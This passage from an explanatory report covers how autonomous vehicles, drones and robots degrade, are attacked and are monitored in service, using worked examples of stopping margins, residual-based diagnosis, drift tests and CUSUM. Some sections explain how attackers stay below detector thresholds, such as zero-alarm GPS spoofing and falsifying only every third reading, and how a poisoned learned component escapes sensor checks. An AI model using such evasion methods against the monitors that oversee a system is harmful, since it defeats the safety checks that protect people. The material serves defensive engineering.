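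Unitree's robots stayed exposed for much longer. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. They published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, at least four months after the first contact, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. In August 2026 another researcher disclosed two more flaws in a Unitree humanoid, and The Hacker News could not confirm in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that any software release fixed them.

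Part of the difference is that DJI's flaw was on its servers, whereas Unitree's was in every robot. Getting owners to install a repair may also take longer than writing it. For example, if a maker writes a repair in 60 days and 10% of the remaining owners install it each week, the average robot waits another 70 days, and 35% of robots are still unrepaired ten weeks after its release. Waymo, which controls its whole fleet, finished its school-bus correction within 18 days of deciding on it. TAS-S's *Research Strand 2* points out that limited and unreliable network connections make it harder to monitor and patch autonomous systems in the field.

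The published dates can also make the window look shorter than it is. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) describes zero-day vulnerabilities, previously unknown flaws that attackers can exploit immediately. If an attacker finds a flaw first, the window opens before anyone else knows about it. Publishing a flaw before its repair is ready warns owners, who can switch off Bluetooth or isolate the robot's network, but it also informs attackers.

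### How much physical harm attackers have caused

Few attacks on deployed autonomous systems are known to have hurt anyone. The people who reported the Romo and Unitree flaws did not intend harm, and the Department of the Interior describes malicious jamming and spoofing as rare in the continental United States. The best numbers on this come from aviation. Aircraft in IATA's programme lost GPS about 1.5 million times in 30.7 million flights from August 2021 to December 2025, yet AOPA believes that the New Mexico crash was the first fatal accident in which interference was a factor.

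Those aircraft had pilots, other navigation equipment and air traffic controllers to help them. A delivery robot may have none of these, so the aviation record is a poor guide to what it would do under the same interference.

The usual reply is that people often fail to detect or report attacks. Two IATA data sets support this, at least for interference. *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counted 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, while aircraft recorded about 40 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The recorded rate was more than 50 times the reported one. The data sets cover different flights and events, so the ratio does not measure under-reporting exactly, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

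The cause of an obvious accident may still be unclear. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, a day after a British maritime security office received reports of GPS interference there, according to gCaptain. Analysts cited in Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* concluded that spoofing was the likely cause, but the shipping company has not confirmed this.

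Under-reporting of interference does not prove that many injuries are hidden, because people tend to notice a collision even if nobody finds out why it happened. Any unrecognised victims are more likely to be among the accidents that investigators have attributed to a fault or human error, which can leave the same evidence as an attack. The known cases therefore suggest that physical harm from attacks has been uncommon so far, but they do not show how uncommon.

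Past evidence is a weaker guide to future cyber-attacks, because the attackers may change. TAS-S acknowledges that much of the UK programme's research assumed well-meaning, careless or unskilled people who caused trouble only occasionally. It leaves open how to protect a system from skilled attackers who keep trying and adapt to its defences, and warns that language models may reduce the knowledge and effort needed for a sophisticated attack.

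## How causes combine and how they are told apart

Several causes can act on one system at once. An old delivery vehicle may have worn brakes, a dirty sensor and a processor that runs more programs than it did at approval, each still within its permitted limit. The table uses the same invented baseline as before.

| Change | Stopping margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 m |
| Braking of 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 m |
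| Reaction time of 0.6 s | 2.2 m |
| Detection distance of 13 m | 2.6 m |
| Weaker braking and slower reaction | 1.1 m |
| Weaker braking and shorter detection | 1.5 m |
| Slower reaction and shorter detection | 0.2 m |
| All three | −0.9 m |

With all three changes, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s (9 km/h), because the losses of 1.1, 2.4 and 2.0 m add up to 5.5 m and only 4.6 m is available. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would have approved all three.

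Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Where a formula exists, engineers can instead divide the margin among the parts. If they allow the brakes to use 1 m, the software 2 m and the sensors 1 m, all three can reach their limits together and still leave 0.6 m of the margin. A learned detector in traffic has no such formula, so testers have to choose the combinations most likely to cause trouble. *Avis* (2021), a testing tool for drones, combines sensor faults with changes of flight mode, because drone software is prone to mishandle a fault during such a change.

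A combination of three changes can be rare for any one vehicle but occur regularly across a fleet. If each of the three changes affects a vehicle on 5% of days, independently of the others, all three coincide on one day in 8,000. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, that means one vehicle every eight days on average. Changes with a common origin coincide more often, because a heavily used vehicle, for example, is likely to have both worn brakes and a scratched sensor.

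### Adaptation can hide a loss of reserve

Many machines compensate for their own wear. Suppose the delivery vehicle's controller measures deceleration during an emergency stop and raises the brake pressure until the deceleration reaches 4 m/s². With new pads, this takes 60% of the maximum pressure.

| Force of the pads compared with new ones | Pressure used | Deceleration | Stopping margin |
|---|---|---|---|
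| 100% | 60% | 4 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 80% | 75% | 4 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 60% | 100% | 4 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 50% | 100% | 3.3 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| 40% | 100% | 2.7 m/s² | 0.6 m |

The pads can lose 40% of their force without any effect on the stopping distance. Losing another 20 points uses up most of the margin. Everyday driving may not reveal even this loss, because pads with 40% of their force left can still deliver a gentle stop of 2 m/s². The wear shows in the brake pressure from the beginning, but only if somebody records the pressure.

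Some control systems are designed to hide faults. Mahdian Zadeh and Ghasemi (2020), in *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems*, insert a block between the controller and the machine that hides the fault from the controller. The design in *Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) corrects more strongly during a fault to keep the visible error within a set limit. Such designs keep a damaged machine usable, but only while its actuators, such as motors or brakes, can deliver what the controller commands. *Output Feedback Adaptive Performance Control* (2026) ties its guarantee of accurate control to how much the actuator can deliver.

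In experiments reported in *"Intelligent" controllers on cheap and small programmable devices* (2013), a controller on a small chip kept a test system close to its target even when the actuator lost power. But control became less accurate when the target changed by a large amount, as it does in an emergency stop, and the control signal reached its limit.

### Repairs with side effects

Fixing one problem can cause another. Suppose a security patch makes the delivery vehicle's computer check a digital signature on 500 sensor messages a second, and each check takes 0.2 milliseconds. The checks take up 10% of a processor core's time, so a core that was busy 85% of the time is now busy 95% of the time.

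In a simple queue where tasks arrive at random, the average delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the processor is busy. The delay therefore triples. If the delay was previously 0.1 of the 0.3 seconds of reaction time, the vehicle now takes 0.5 seconds to react and its margin falls to 3 m. A test of the patch alone would show a delay of only 0.2 milliseconds per message.

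*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents a defence that identifies the sensors under attack and replaces their readings with estimates. In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, the defence needed only modest extra computing time and memory. It had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%. A false positive can change the vehicle's behaviour, because the software then ignores a healthy sensor. Ordinary updates can have similar side effects, as when Waymo's new prediction method made an older feature move cars past school buses.

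### A fleet that changes together

Operators often keep spare vehicles in case some break down. Suppose a hospital has ten delivery robots and needs eight. If each is out of service 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, the hospital has too few robots for about seven and a half hours a year. Adding two more robots reduces this to about a minute a year.

Suppose a faulty update stops every robot in a hospital for one day a year. The hospital then has no working robots that day, however many it owns. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in the San Francisco blackout, when their shared design led many of them to request help at once.

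Shared software also makes faults harder to find. An operator can usually spot a worn vehicle because it behaves differently from the others, but after a bad update all the vehicles change together, so none stands out. Keeping part of the fleet on the old version restores the comparison, but if the update is a security patch, those vehicles stay open to attack.

### From a wrong reading to its cause

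A dirty sensor needs cleaning and a hacked one needs a security team, so operators have to find out which they have. Most methods start with the residual,

r = y − ŷ

where y is the measured value and ŷ is the value that a model predicts. If a drone flying at 10 m/s was at the 100 m mark one second ago, the model predicts 110 m. A GPS reading of 150 m then gives a residual of 40 m. Small residuals are normal because every sensor is slightly noisy.

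A single residual can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose the drone's reported position suddenly jumps. The drone has two GPS receivers, a camera that locates the drone by matching the ground to a stored map, and a radio noise meter. The first three residuals in the table compare a position with an estimate from the motion sensors, and the last compares radio noise with its usual level.

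| Cause | Main GPS | Spare GPS | Camera and map | Radio noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed receiver | large | small | small | small |
| Jamming | large or missing | large or missing | small | large |
| Spoofing | large | large, in the same direction | small | often small |
| Outdated map | small | small | large | small |

With only the main GPS, the first three causes can look identical. Some receivers keep reporting their last position after they lose the signal. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) shows that the residual then grows at the ship's speed, just as it would if a spoofer dragged the reported position backwards at that speed.

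Real measurements also do not always match the table. *Detecting and Mitigating Attacks on GPS Devices* describes a test in which a jammer disrupted a receiver's navigation while the receiver's built-in jamming indicator reported an extremely low probability of jamming.

Residuals are better at showing where a problem is than whether someone caused it on purpose. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers physically jammed a robot's wheel in one run and used a malicious program to change its wheel speeds in another. The detector diagnosed an actuator attack both times. It would probably have given the same diagnosis if the wheel had jammed by accident.

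Another clue is how long the disagreement lasts. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) assumes that sensors sometimes fail briefly, as GPS does in a tunnel. Each sensor reports a range of possible values, and if the ranges of two sensors don't overlap, at least one must be wrong. The method allows each sensor a certain number of wrong readings, such as one in any three, and treats any more as an attack, so it also counts a permanently broken sensor as an attack. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) adds that the method doesn't account for an attacker who imitates a brief fault, for example by falsifying only every third reading.

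*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) distinguishes faults from attacks by the direction of the disturbance. In the paper's simulated system, a fault disturbs two measured quantities in the ratio 2 to 5, and an attacker's false command disturbs them in the ratio 3 to 2. The method estimates the unexplained disturbance and picks the cause whose direction is closer. It was correct in both of the paper's simulations, one of a fault and one of an attack.

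However, Roy and Dey assume that a fault and an attack never happen together. If one unit of each occurred at once, the combined push would be (5, 7). This is 2.0 units from the fault direction and 3.1 from the attack direction, so the method would report a fault and miss the attack. Other researchers simulated such combinations in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), including an attack on an actuator during a sensor fault.

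### An experiment with faults, weather and attacks

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tested diagnosis on a simulated oil site with four wells and 15 instruments. In some of the 72-hour runs, they introduced a lasting sensor fault, a distortion from heat or dust, or false data from an attacker. They fitted a physics model of the wells to normal data and used a trained classifier to identify the cause from the residuals, which are the differences between the instrument readings and the model's predictions.

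The classifier was right for 89.9% of the six-hour stretches of data that the researchers scored. That figure includes normal operation, the easiest category, and leaves out stretches in which a deviation had begun but was still too small to notice. The classifier did much worse on attacks at the moment of the alarm.

| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
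|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Heat or dust | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

Attacks set off the alarm soonest, when the classifier had little evidence and that evidence looked like a fault. Some confusion between the two was unavoidable because the researchers had made certain single-sensor faults and attacks almost identical.

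Acting on an unreliable diagnosis can be worse than having no diagnosis. Under the costs that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack, because 58% of attacks were labelled harmless. Sending doubtful cases to a human analyst cost less than either. A moving vehicle can't wait for an analyst, so it has to respond before anyone knows the cause.

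The diagnosis also depended on an accurate model. At a new simulated site, the system labelled every alarm an attack until the researchers fitted its physical model to normal data from that site. An ageing vehicle may have the same problem if its model still describes the vehicle as it was when new.

Results from simulations may not carry over to real machines. In *On-board Deep-learning-based Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Cause Detection and Identification* (2020), software that identified the cause of drone malfunctions was 99% accurate on simulated data but at most 85% accurate on experimental data. That study did not include cyber-attacks. According to *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, research on separating faults from attacks has concentrated on power systems, so there is little direct evidence about vehicles.

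### Attackers who know the model

An attacker who can calculate ŷ can choose a false y close to it. The prediction may then follow the false readings, because navigation software uses each accepted reading to correct its position estimate. Suppose the drone ignores residuals below 5 m and moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each GPS reading. If the attacker keeps the reading 4 m to the side of the prediction, the estimate shifts by 1 m every second. After a minute the estimate is 60 m off, though no residual has exceeded 4 m. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calls attacks that stay below the alarm level "zero-alarm attacks".

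Aljumaily and colleagues tested their system against an attacker who knew most of their model and kept the physical residuals near zero. The system raised an alarm in 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but correctly identified only 2% as attacks. They suggest it detected this many because the attacker ignored how slowly the wells change temperature. A better-informed attacker might have escaped detection more often.

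An independent measurement makes a sensor attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify it as well. Muniraj and Farhood (2017), in *A Framework for Detection of Sensor Attacks on Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, separate sensors that rely on outside signals, such as GPS, from internal ones, such as accelerometers and airspeed sensors. When false GPS data shifts a drone's apparent position, the autopilot steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, and the internal sensors can reveal this turn. In their simulations, the angle between the drone's direction of travel and its planned path stayed within 5 degrees in turbulence but grew well beyond that under attack.

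A spare GPS receiver gives much less protection, since both receivers pick up the same false signal. Motion sensors don't depend on GPS, but in the earlier example they drifted 18 m in a minute, which would hide a false shift of 15 m but not one of 60 m. A camera that matches the ground to a map doesn't accumulate errors like this. However, *Towards the Detection of GPS Spoofing Attacks against Drones* notes that one such method needs someone to prepare images of the whole flight area beforehand.

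Where the second measurement is taken also matters. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine it controls. They prove that comparing the two detectors' results can distinguish faults in the machine from attacks on data, but they tested the method only in simulation.

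Extra sensors don't help when the readings are correct but an attacker has poisoned the learned component that interprets them. The residuals stay small even though the drone makes a bad decision. Researchers at Georgia Tech have developed a tool called FIRA that investigators can use after a crash to find out whether a tampered model caused it, even if the crash destroyed the drone's computer.

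## Detecting a change in behaviour from operating data

An operator has to notice a change before anyone can look for its cause. Vehicles record far more data than people can read, so engineers choose a few quantities to watch and decide how large a change should raise an alarm.

### Choosing what to measure

The data a vehicle already records, such as battery temperature, error codes and processor load, are easy to monitor but may have little to do with the reasons for believing that the vehicle is safe. Engineers usually chose to record them to help build or repair the vehicle. An operator could collect these data for years without learning whether the vehicle misses more pedestrians than it did in its tests.

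Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety case instead. They ask what could happen in service to undermine each of its claims, evidence and assumptions. For every answer, engineers write down what to monitor, how to measure it and what value should trigger a response. The table gives some of the results for a self-driving car's object detector.

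| What would undermine the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than in its tests | missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in the tests |
| The streets differ from those in the tests | light levels, colours and surfaces in camera images | images outside the range of the test images |
| The camera is out of calibration | time since the last calibration | more than six months |
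| Somebody has changed the detector | software version | a version that nobody has approved |

Some of these monitors need only a maintenance record or a version number. The 10% trigger is stricter than the safety requirement because the detector in the example did better in tests than it had to. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and perhaps to revise the safety case, before the vehicle becomes unacceptably dangerous.

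This method gives a reason for each monitor and exposes claims that have no monitor. However, it depends on engineers anticipating the problem. They will not monitor an assumption they never wrote down, such as that pedestrians cross from the right. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave its evaluation in service to later work.

A trigger also needs enough data. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in its tests. Even if nothing changes, about 32% of 1,000-mile stretches will have three or more misses by chance. That is at least 50% above the expected two, well over the 10% limit. Over 200,000 miles, the operator expects 400 misses, and chance typically moves that total by about 20. A 10% rise adds 40, which is enough to stand out. Waymo's fleet drives two million miles a week and would cover that distance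 in less than a day, while a fleet that drives 2,000 miles a week would need almost two years.

### Leading and lagging indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measured quantity with a threshold to show whether claims in the safety case still hold. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) add a third element, exposure, the time or number of operations over which the threshold applies. One of their indicators for a self-steering aircraft sets a limit of one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations.

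A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator measures something that engineers expect to change before anyone gets hurt. For the delivery vehicle, this could be the number of stops that end less than 2 m from an obstacle. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept a set of indicators that are all lagging.

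Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, an operator might count emergency stops to check the claim that the vehicle brakes for pedestrians. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, it makes no emergency stop, so the count stays low.

### Rules checked while the vehicle runs

In run-time verification, a program checks the vehicle's behaviour against exact rules while it operates. Engineers often write the rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. A rule for the delivery vehicle could require that whenever it is moving at 8 m/s or more and an obstacle is 15 m away or less, it brakes at 4 m/s² or harder within 0.3 seconds. In symbols,

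□((v ≥ 8 ∧ d ≤ 15) → ◇[0, 0.3] a ≥ 4)

Here v is the speed, d the measured distance to the obstacle and a the deceleration. The box □ means "at all times", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if so, then", and ◇[0, 0.3] means "at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds". At each new sensor reading, the monitor checks whether both conditions to the left of the arrow are true. If they are, it starts a 0.3-second timer, and it records a violation if the deceleration has not reached 4 m/s² by the time the timer runs out.

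Some tools, such as *RTAMT* (2025), also calculate how far a system is from breaking a rule, which is called its robustness. Suppose a rule requires a vehicle to reach at least 4.0 m/s² of braking in emergency stops. If its strongest braking falls from 4.6 to 4.1 m/s² over a year, the vehicle still meets the rule, but its robustness has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 m/s², so operators can detect the decline before the rule is broken.

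Checking many rules needs little computing power. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a test in which a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, checked 60 rules during two hours of driving on public roads. The test does not show that those rules would catch a dangerous change.

A monitor can overlook a violation when the measurements used in its rule are wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian, for example, d never falls to 15 m, the condition on the left stays false and the monitor records no violation. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to avoid relying on a list of detected objects by applying rules to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs. In a simple simulated navigation task, its monitor gave the correct verdict more than 96% of the time.

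Its F1 score was lower, at 0.80 to 0.85. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real events that raise an alarm, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Agreement also counts the times a monitor correctly raises no alarm, so it can be high even for a monitor that misses many events.

### Tests for a shift in the inputs

Distribution shift can make a detector worse without breaking any rule. Engineers look for it by comparing recent inputs with those from the time of approval. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time. Suppose 20% of the delivery vehicle's images were darker than a certain level at approval and 45% are darker than that this month, a gap of 0.25. The test finds the largest such gap at any level of brightness and raises an alarm if that gap is larger than chance would explain.

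A test for a shift in the inputs can start on the first day of service because it doesn't require knowing whether each image contained a pedestrian. But the shift it detects may be harmless. For example, images may be darker in November while the lidar works as well as before. The test can also miss a harmful change that leaves the inputs looking the same, such as when people at the kerb begin to step out instead of waiting.

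Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often such tests raise false alarms. He drew a sample of census records each day for 30 simulated days and compared it with the full set. The records never changed, so every alarm was false. One of the tests, the population stability index, sorts values into ten groups and compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the full set.

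| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, population stability index | Days with a false alarm, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages over five repetitions. With 50 records in ten groups, each group holds about five, so a difference of two or three records looks like a large shift. Another test in the comparison, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced on purpose, so a low rate of false alarms is not enough on its own. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the larger changes on up to 90% of days. Camera images are far more complex than census records, so these rates may not apply to vehicles.

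An alternative is to monitor the vehicle's prediction errors. A self-driving car predicts where other road users will be in a few seconds, so it can soon compare each prediction with where they went. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that these errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group held between 6% and 42% of the errors, depending on the prediction model and the set of recordings. An alarm threshold that suits a motorway would therefore cause too many alarms in a city centre. Guo and Su adjust the threshold according to which group the current errors appear to belong to, and they report faster detection with fewer false alarms than with fixed thresholds on the same recordings.

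### Adding up the evidence

Guo and Su built their detector on CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a standard method for finding the moment at which a rate or an average changes. It adds up small pieces of evidence until the total is convincing:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(g(x)/f(x)))

Here x is the newest observation, f(x) is its probability if nothing has changed, and g(x) is its probability if the change has happened. The total S starts at zero, and the method raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

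Suppose a delivery fleet normally has 2 near misses a week, and its operator wants to know if the rate doubles to 4. If the near misses occur independently, the probability of x of them in a week with an average of λ is e^(−λ)·λ^x/x!, known as the Poisson distribution. Dividing the probability for λ = 4 by the one for λ = 2 gives 2^x·e^(−2), so each week contributes

x · ln 2 − 2

A week with three or more near misses raises the total, and a quieter week lowers it. The total cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a good year would push it so low that the next alarm would be delayed. In this invented record, the rate doubles after week 3 and the alarm threshold is ln 100, or about 4.61.

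| Week | Near misses | Evidence | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 3 | +0.08 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.61 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 6 | +2.16 | 3.86 |
| 9 | 5 | +1.47 | 5.33 (alarm) |

After the near-miss rate doubles, each week adds an average of 4 ln 2 − 2 = 0.77 units of evidence, so the total reaches 4.61 in about six weeks. No single week in the record would have been convincing evidence of the change, since even a fleet with the old rate has five or more near misses in about one week out of 19.

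The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. With a threshold of ln 100, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. Lowering it to ln 10 cuts the delay to about three weeks, but false alarms may then come as often as every ten weeks on average.

The operator also needs the correct normal rate. If the fleet drives twice as far, near misses will double even though the vehicles have not changed, so the operator should scale the expected number to the distance driven. The expected number may also vary with the calendar, as with school-bus violations, which fall to zero every summer. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts CUSUM to such patterns, using data on calls to a call centre.

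### When the events are rare

Serious collisions are much rarer than near misses. If the events in the example were 100 times rarer, the rate would double from 0.02 to 0.04 a week, and each week would add only 0.0077 units of evidence. The evidence would take about 600 weeks, or more than 11 years, to reach the threshold. Detection takes about 24 events in both cases, and a small fleet may be scrapped before it has had that many.

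A fleet 100 times larger would have events as often as in the first example, which would bring the delay back to six weeks. Larger changes are also quicker to detect. If the rare events became ten times as frequent, the same test would take about 39 weeks.

The main argument for leading indicators is that operators can use them to detect a change sooner. If near misses are 100 times as common as collisions and the two rise together, an operator can learn from six weeks of near misses what would take 11 years to learn from collisions.

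Denney and Pai give an illustrative example of how risk can grow in the meantime. A neural network steers an aircraft along a runway, and a safeguard disengages the network if its position estimate is too far off. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. To free the runway sooner, the operator allows larger errors before the safeguard acts. By the original standard, the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Combining the tests with the operations lowers its success rate to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71%. The failures also suggest that dirt or weather hides the runway markings more often than the safety case assumed.

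Together, these two revisions raise the estimated risk of a sideways overrun by a factor of 1.49, from one in about 63,000 taxi operations to one in 42,000. The risk remains in the same broad category. To detect this increase from overruns alone, an operator using CUSUM would need about 66 overruns, in some 2.7 million taxi operations. In the example, the operator then also relaxes the emergency braking, and the risk rises to 15 times its original level, possibly without a single overrun.

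Leading indicators can be noisy, however. Denney and Pai allow the safeguard at most 2 failures in 10 operations. If it kept failing 25% of the time, as it did in its tests, it would still exceed this limit in 47% of 10-operation periods and fail four or more times in 22% of them.

More seriously, a leading indicator may not predict harm at all. Near misses may double because the fleet has moved to busier streets, where it drives slowly and causes no injuries. Collisions may also double while near misses stay the same, if the vehicles fail to detect certain people and so never brake for them. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee an indicator's predictive power in advance. They propose extra monitors to detect accidents that the leading indicators gave no warning of. This check is sensible, but it relies on accidents happening, so it can be as slow as a lagging indicator.

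The objection is weaker when engineers understand how the indicator is connected to the harm. For example, the pressure needed to brake with worn pads is a good leading indicator, because once it reaches its maximum, further wear must lengthen the stopping distance.

### A software update on four test vehicles

Few studies measure both detection delay and false alarms on working machines. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a system at the University of Stuttgart, in which four small driverless vehicles park themselves with the help of seven programs on a central server. The researchers recorded each program's processor and memory use every second.

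The researchers first introduced faults on purpose and tested how well different detectors found them. A simple detector that flags unusually large deviations had a recall of 60% but a precision of only 6%, or about 16 false alarms for every correct one. They then trained a neural network to choose the most suitable of seven detectors for each program, which raised precision to 71% and recall to 68%, for an F1 score of 0.69.

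Next, they installed a real software update that changed how the server scheduled its work. Three statistical tests, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov, checked the data for a shift and triggered an alarm only if all three detected one. The alarm came about ten minutes after the update. The fault detector became less reliable because the update had changed what normal operation looked like. Its F1 score fell to 0.52 and recovered to 0.65 after retraining.

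Ten minutes is fast, but this result comes from one update. The researchers did not measure how often the shift alarm goes off when nothing has changed. False alarms are a concern because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov reading for one program was already 0.1475 before the update, just below the alarm threshold of 0.15. Requiring all three tests to agree may prevent many false alarms, but the experiment does not show how many. The data also describe the load on a server rather than the vehicles' driving, so a similar update could make driving more dangerous without changing the data.

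### Alarm fatigue

A short detection delay is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, because a detector can achieve a short delay by flagging every run immediately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point, so it ranks detectors by speed only if they catch at least 40% of failures and leave at least 40% of successful runs unflagged.

False alarms add up across monitors. If an operator runs 50 CUSUM tests and each raises a false alarm every 100 weeks, staff will get a false alarm every two weeks. If a real change occurs once a year, they will get about 26 false alarms for each real one. Singh describes the result as alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

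A common way to reduce false alarms is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Singh concludes that this greatly reduced them, but his detailed counts are the same with and without the correction. There is better evidence for requiring two different monitors to agree. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a robot's run counted as failing only if both its observations and its planned actions looked unusual. This caught 91% of failures. A more sensitive version caught all of them but very often raised false alarms.

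Monitors for autonomous driving still miss many likely collisions or raise too many false alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how well monitors detect moments in recorded traffic when a car's planned path would have led to a collision. When the best monitor raised one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34% and 54% of these moments, depending on the planning software. When it raised one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. An operator might tolerate one false alarm an hour, but the recordings lasted only 50 minutes, too short to measure such a rate.

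### Missing and late answers

Many of the most useful indicators can only be calculated if someone knows what really happened. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) describe an indicator for a traffic-cone detector. The indicator is the number of cones missed in each camera image divided by the number actually present. This works in their simulator, where the position of every cone is known, but a car on a real road has no record of the cones it misses.

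The vehicle can find some of its own mistakes a moment later. If it first detects a pedestrian at 7 m on an open street, it probably missed the same person at 15 m. To find people the vehicle never detects, the operator needs another sensor or human reviewers. The reviewers must also look at images in which the detector found nobody, because some of them contain people it missed.

Suppose the detector misses 2 people in 1,000 and reviewers check images of 1,000 people a week. They will find about 2 misses a week, so CUSUM would take six weeks to detect a doubling of the miss rate. If each image waits three weeks for review, the alarm comes nine weeks after the change.

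Outsiders wait much longer to detect a change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that reached a public database through media reports between July 2014 and February 2025. There were none in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. Even if the underlying rate had been steady beforehand, a doubling would have taken about 88 weeks to reach the CUSUM threshold, plus another 24 for the reports to arrive. Abraham and colleagues also warn that such counts mix changes in risk with growth in driving and press attention. California's mandatory collision reports and mileage figures give a better picture, but only for that state.

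### Why updates restart the count

Evidence about one version of the software may not apply to the next. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to record which version each indicator's data came from, and to consider whether an update makes new indicators necessary. If the delivery fleet gets new software every four weeks and its operator restarts CUSUM each time, a doubled rate of near misses will add only 3.1 units of evidence on average before the next restart, and the total will usually stay below 4.61.

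Carrying the old total forward avoids this delay but assumes that the update did not affect the events being counted. An update can do so unintentionally, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it changed how the cars behaved at school buses. An operator can keep two counts, one that restarts with each version and one that continues across versions. The continuous count suits brake wear and other changes that new software does not reset.

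An operator who restarts the total must also decide what rate to treat as normal. The method in *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020) sets the total back to zero after each alarm and re-estimates the average from recent data, so that it can detect the next attack. If an operator did the same after a bad update had doubled near misses to 4 a week, 4 would become the normal rate and the alarm would stop.

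## Adapting or falling back during operation

An autonomous system that detects a change may have to respond before anyone can repair it. It can look for another way to do its job with the parts that still work, or stop doing some or all of it until help arrives.

### The adaptation loop

Software that adapts itself usually runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The steps share a store of knowledge, which holds the requirements, the current settings and a model of the system. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) used a method they call ENTRUST to build such a loop for a simulated underwater vehicle.

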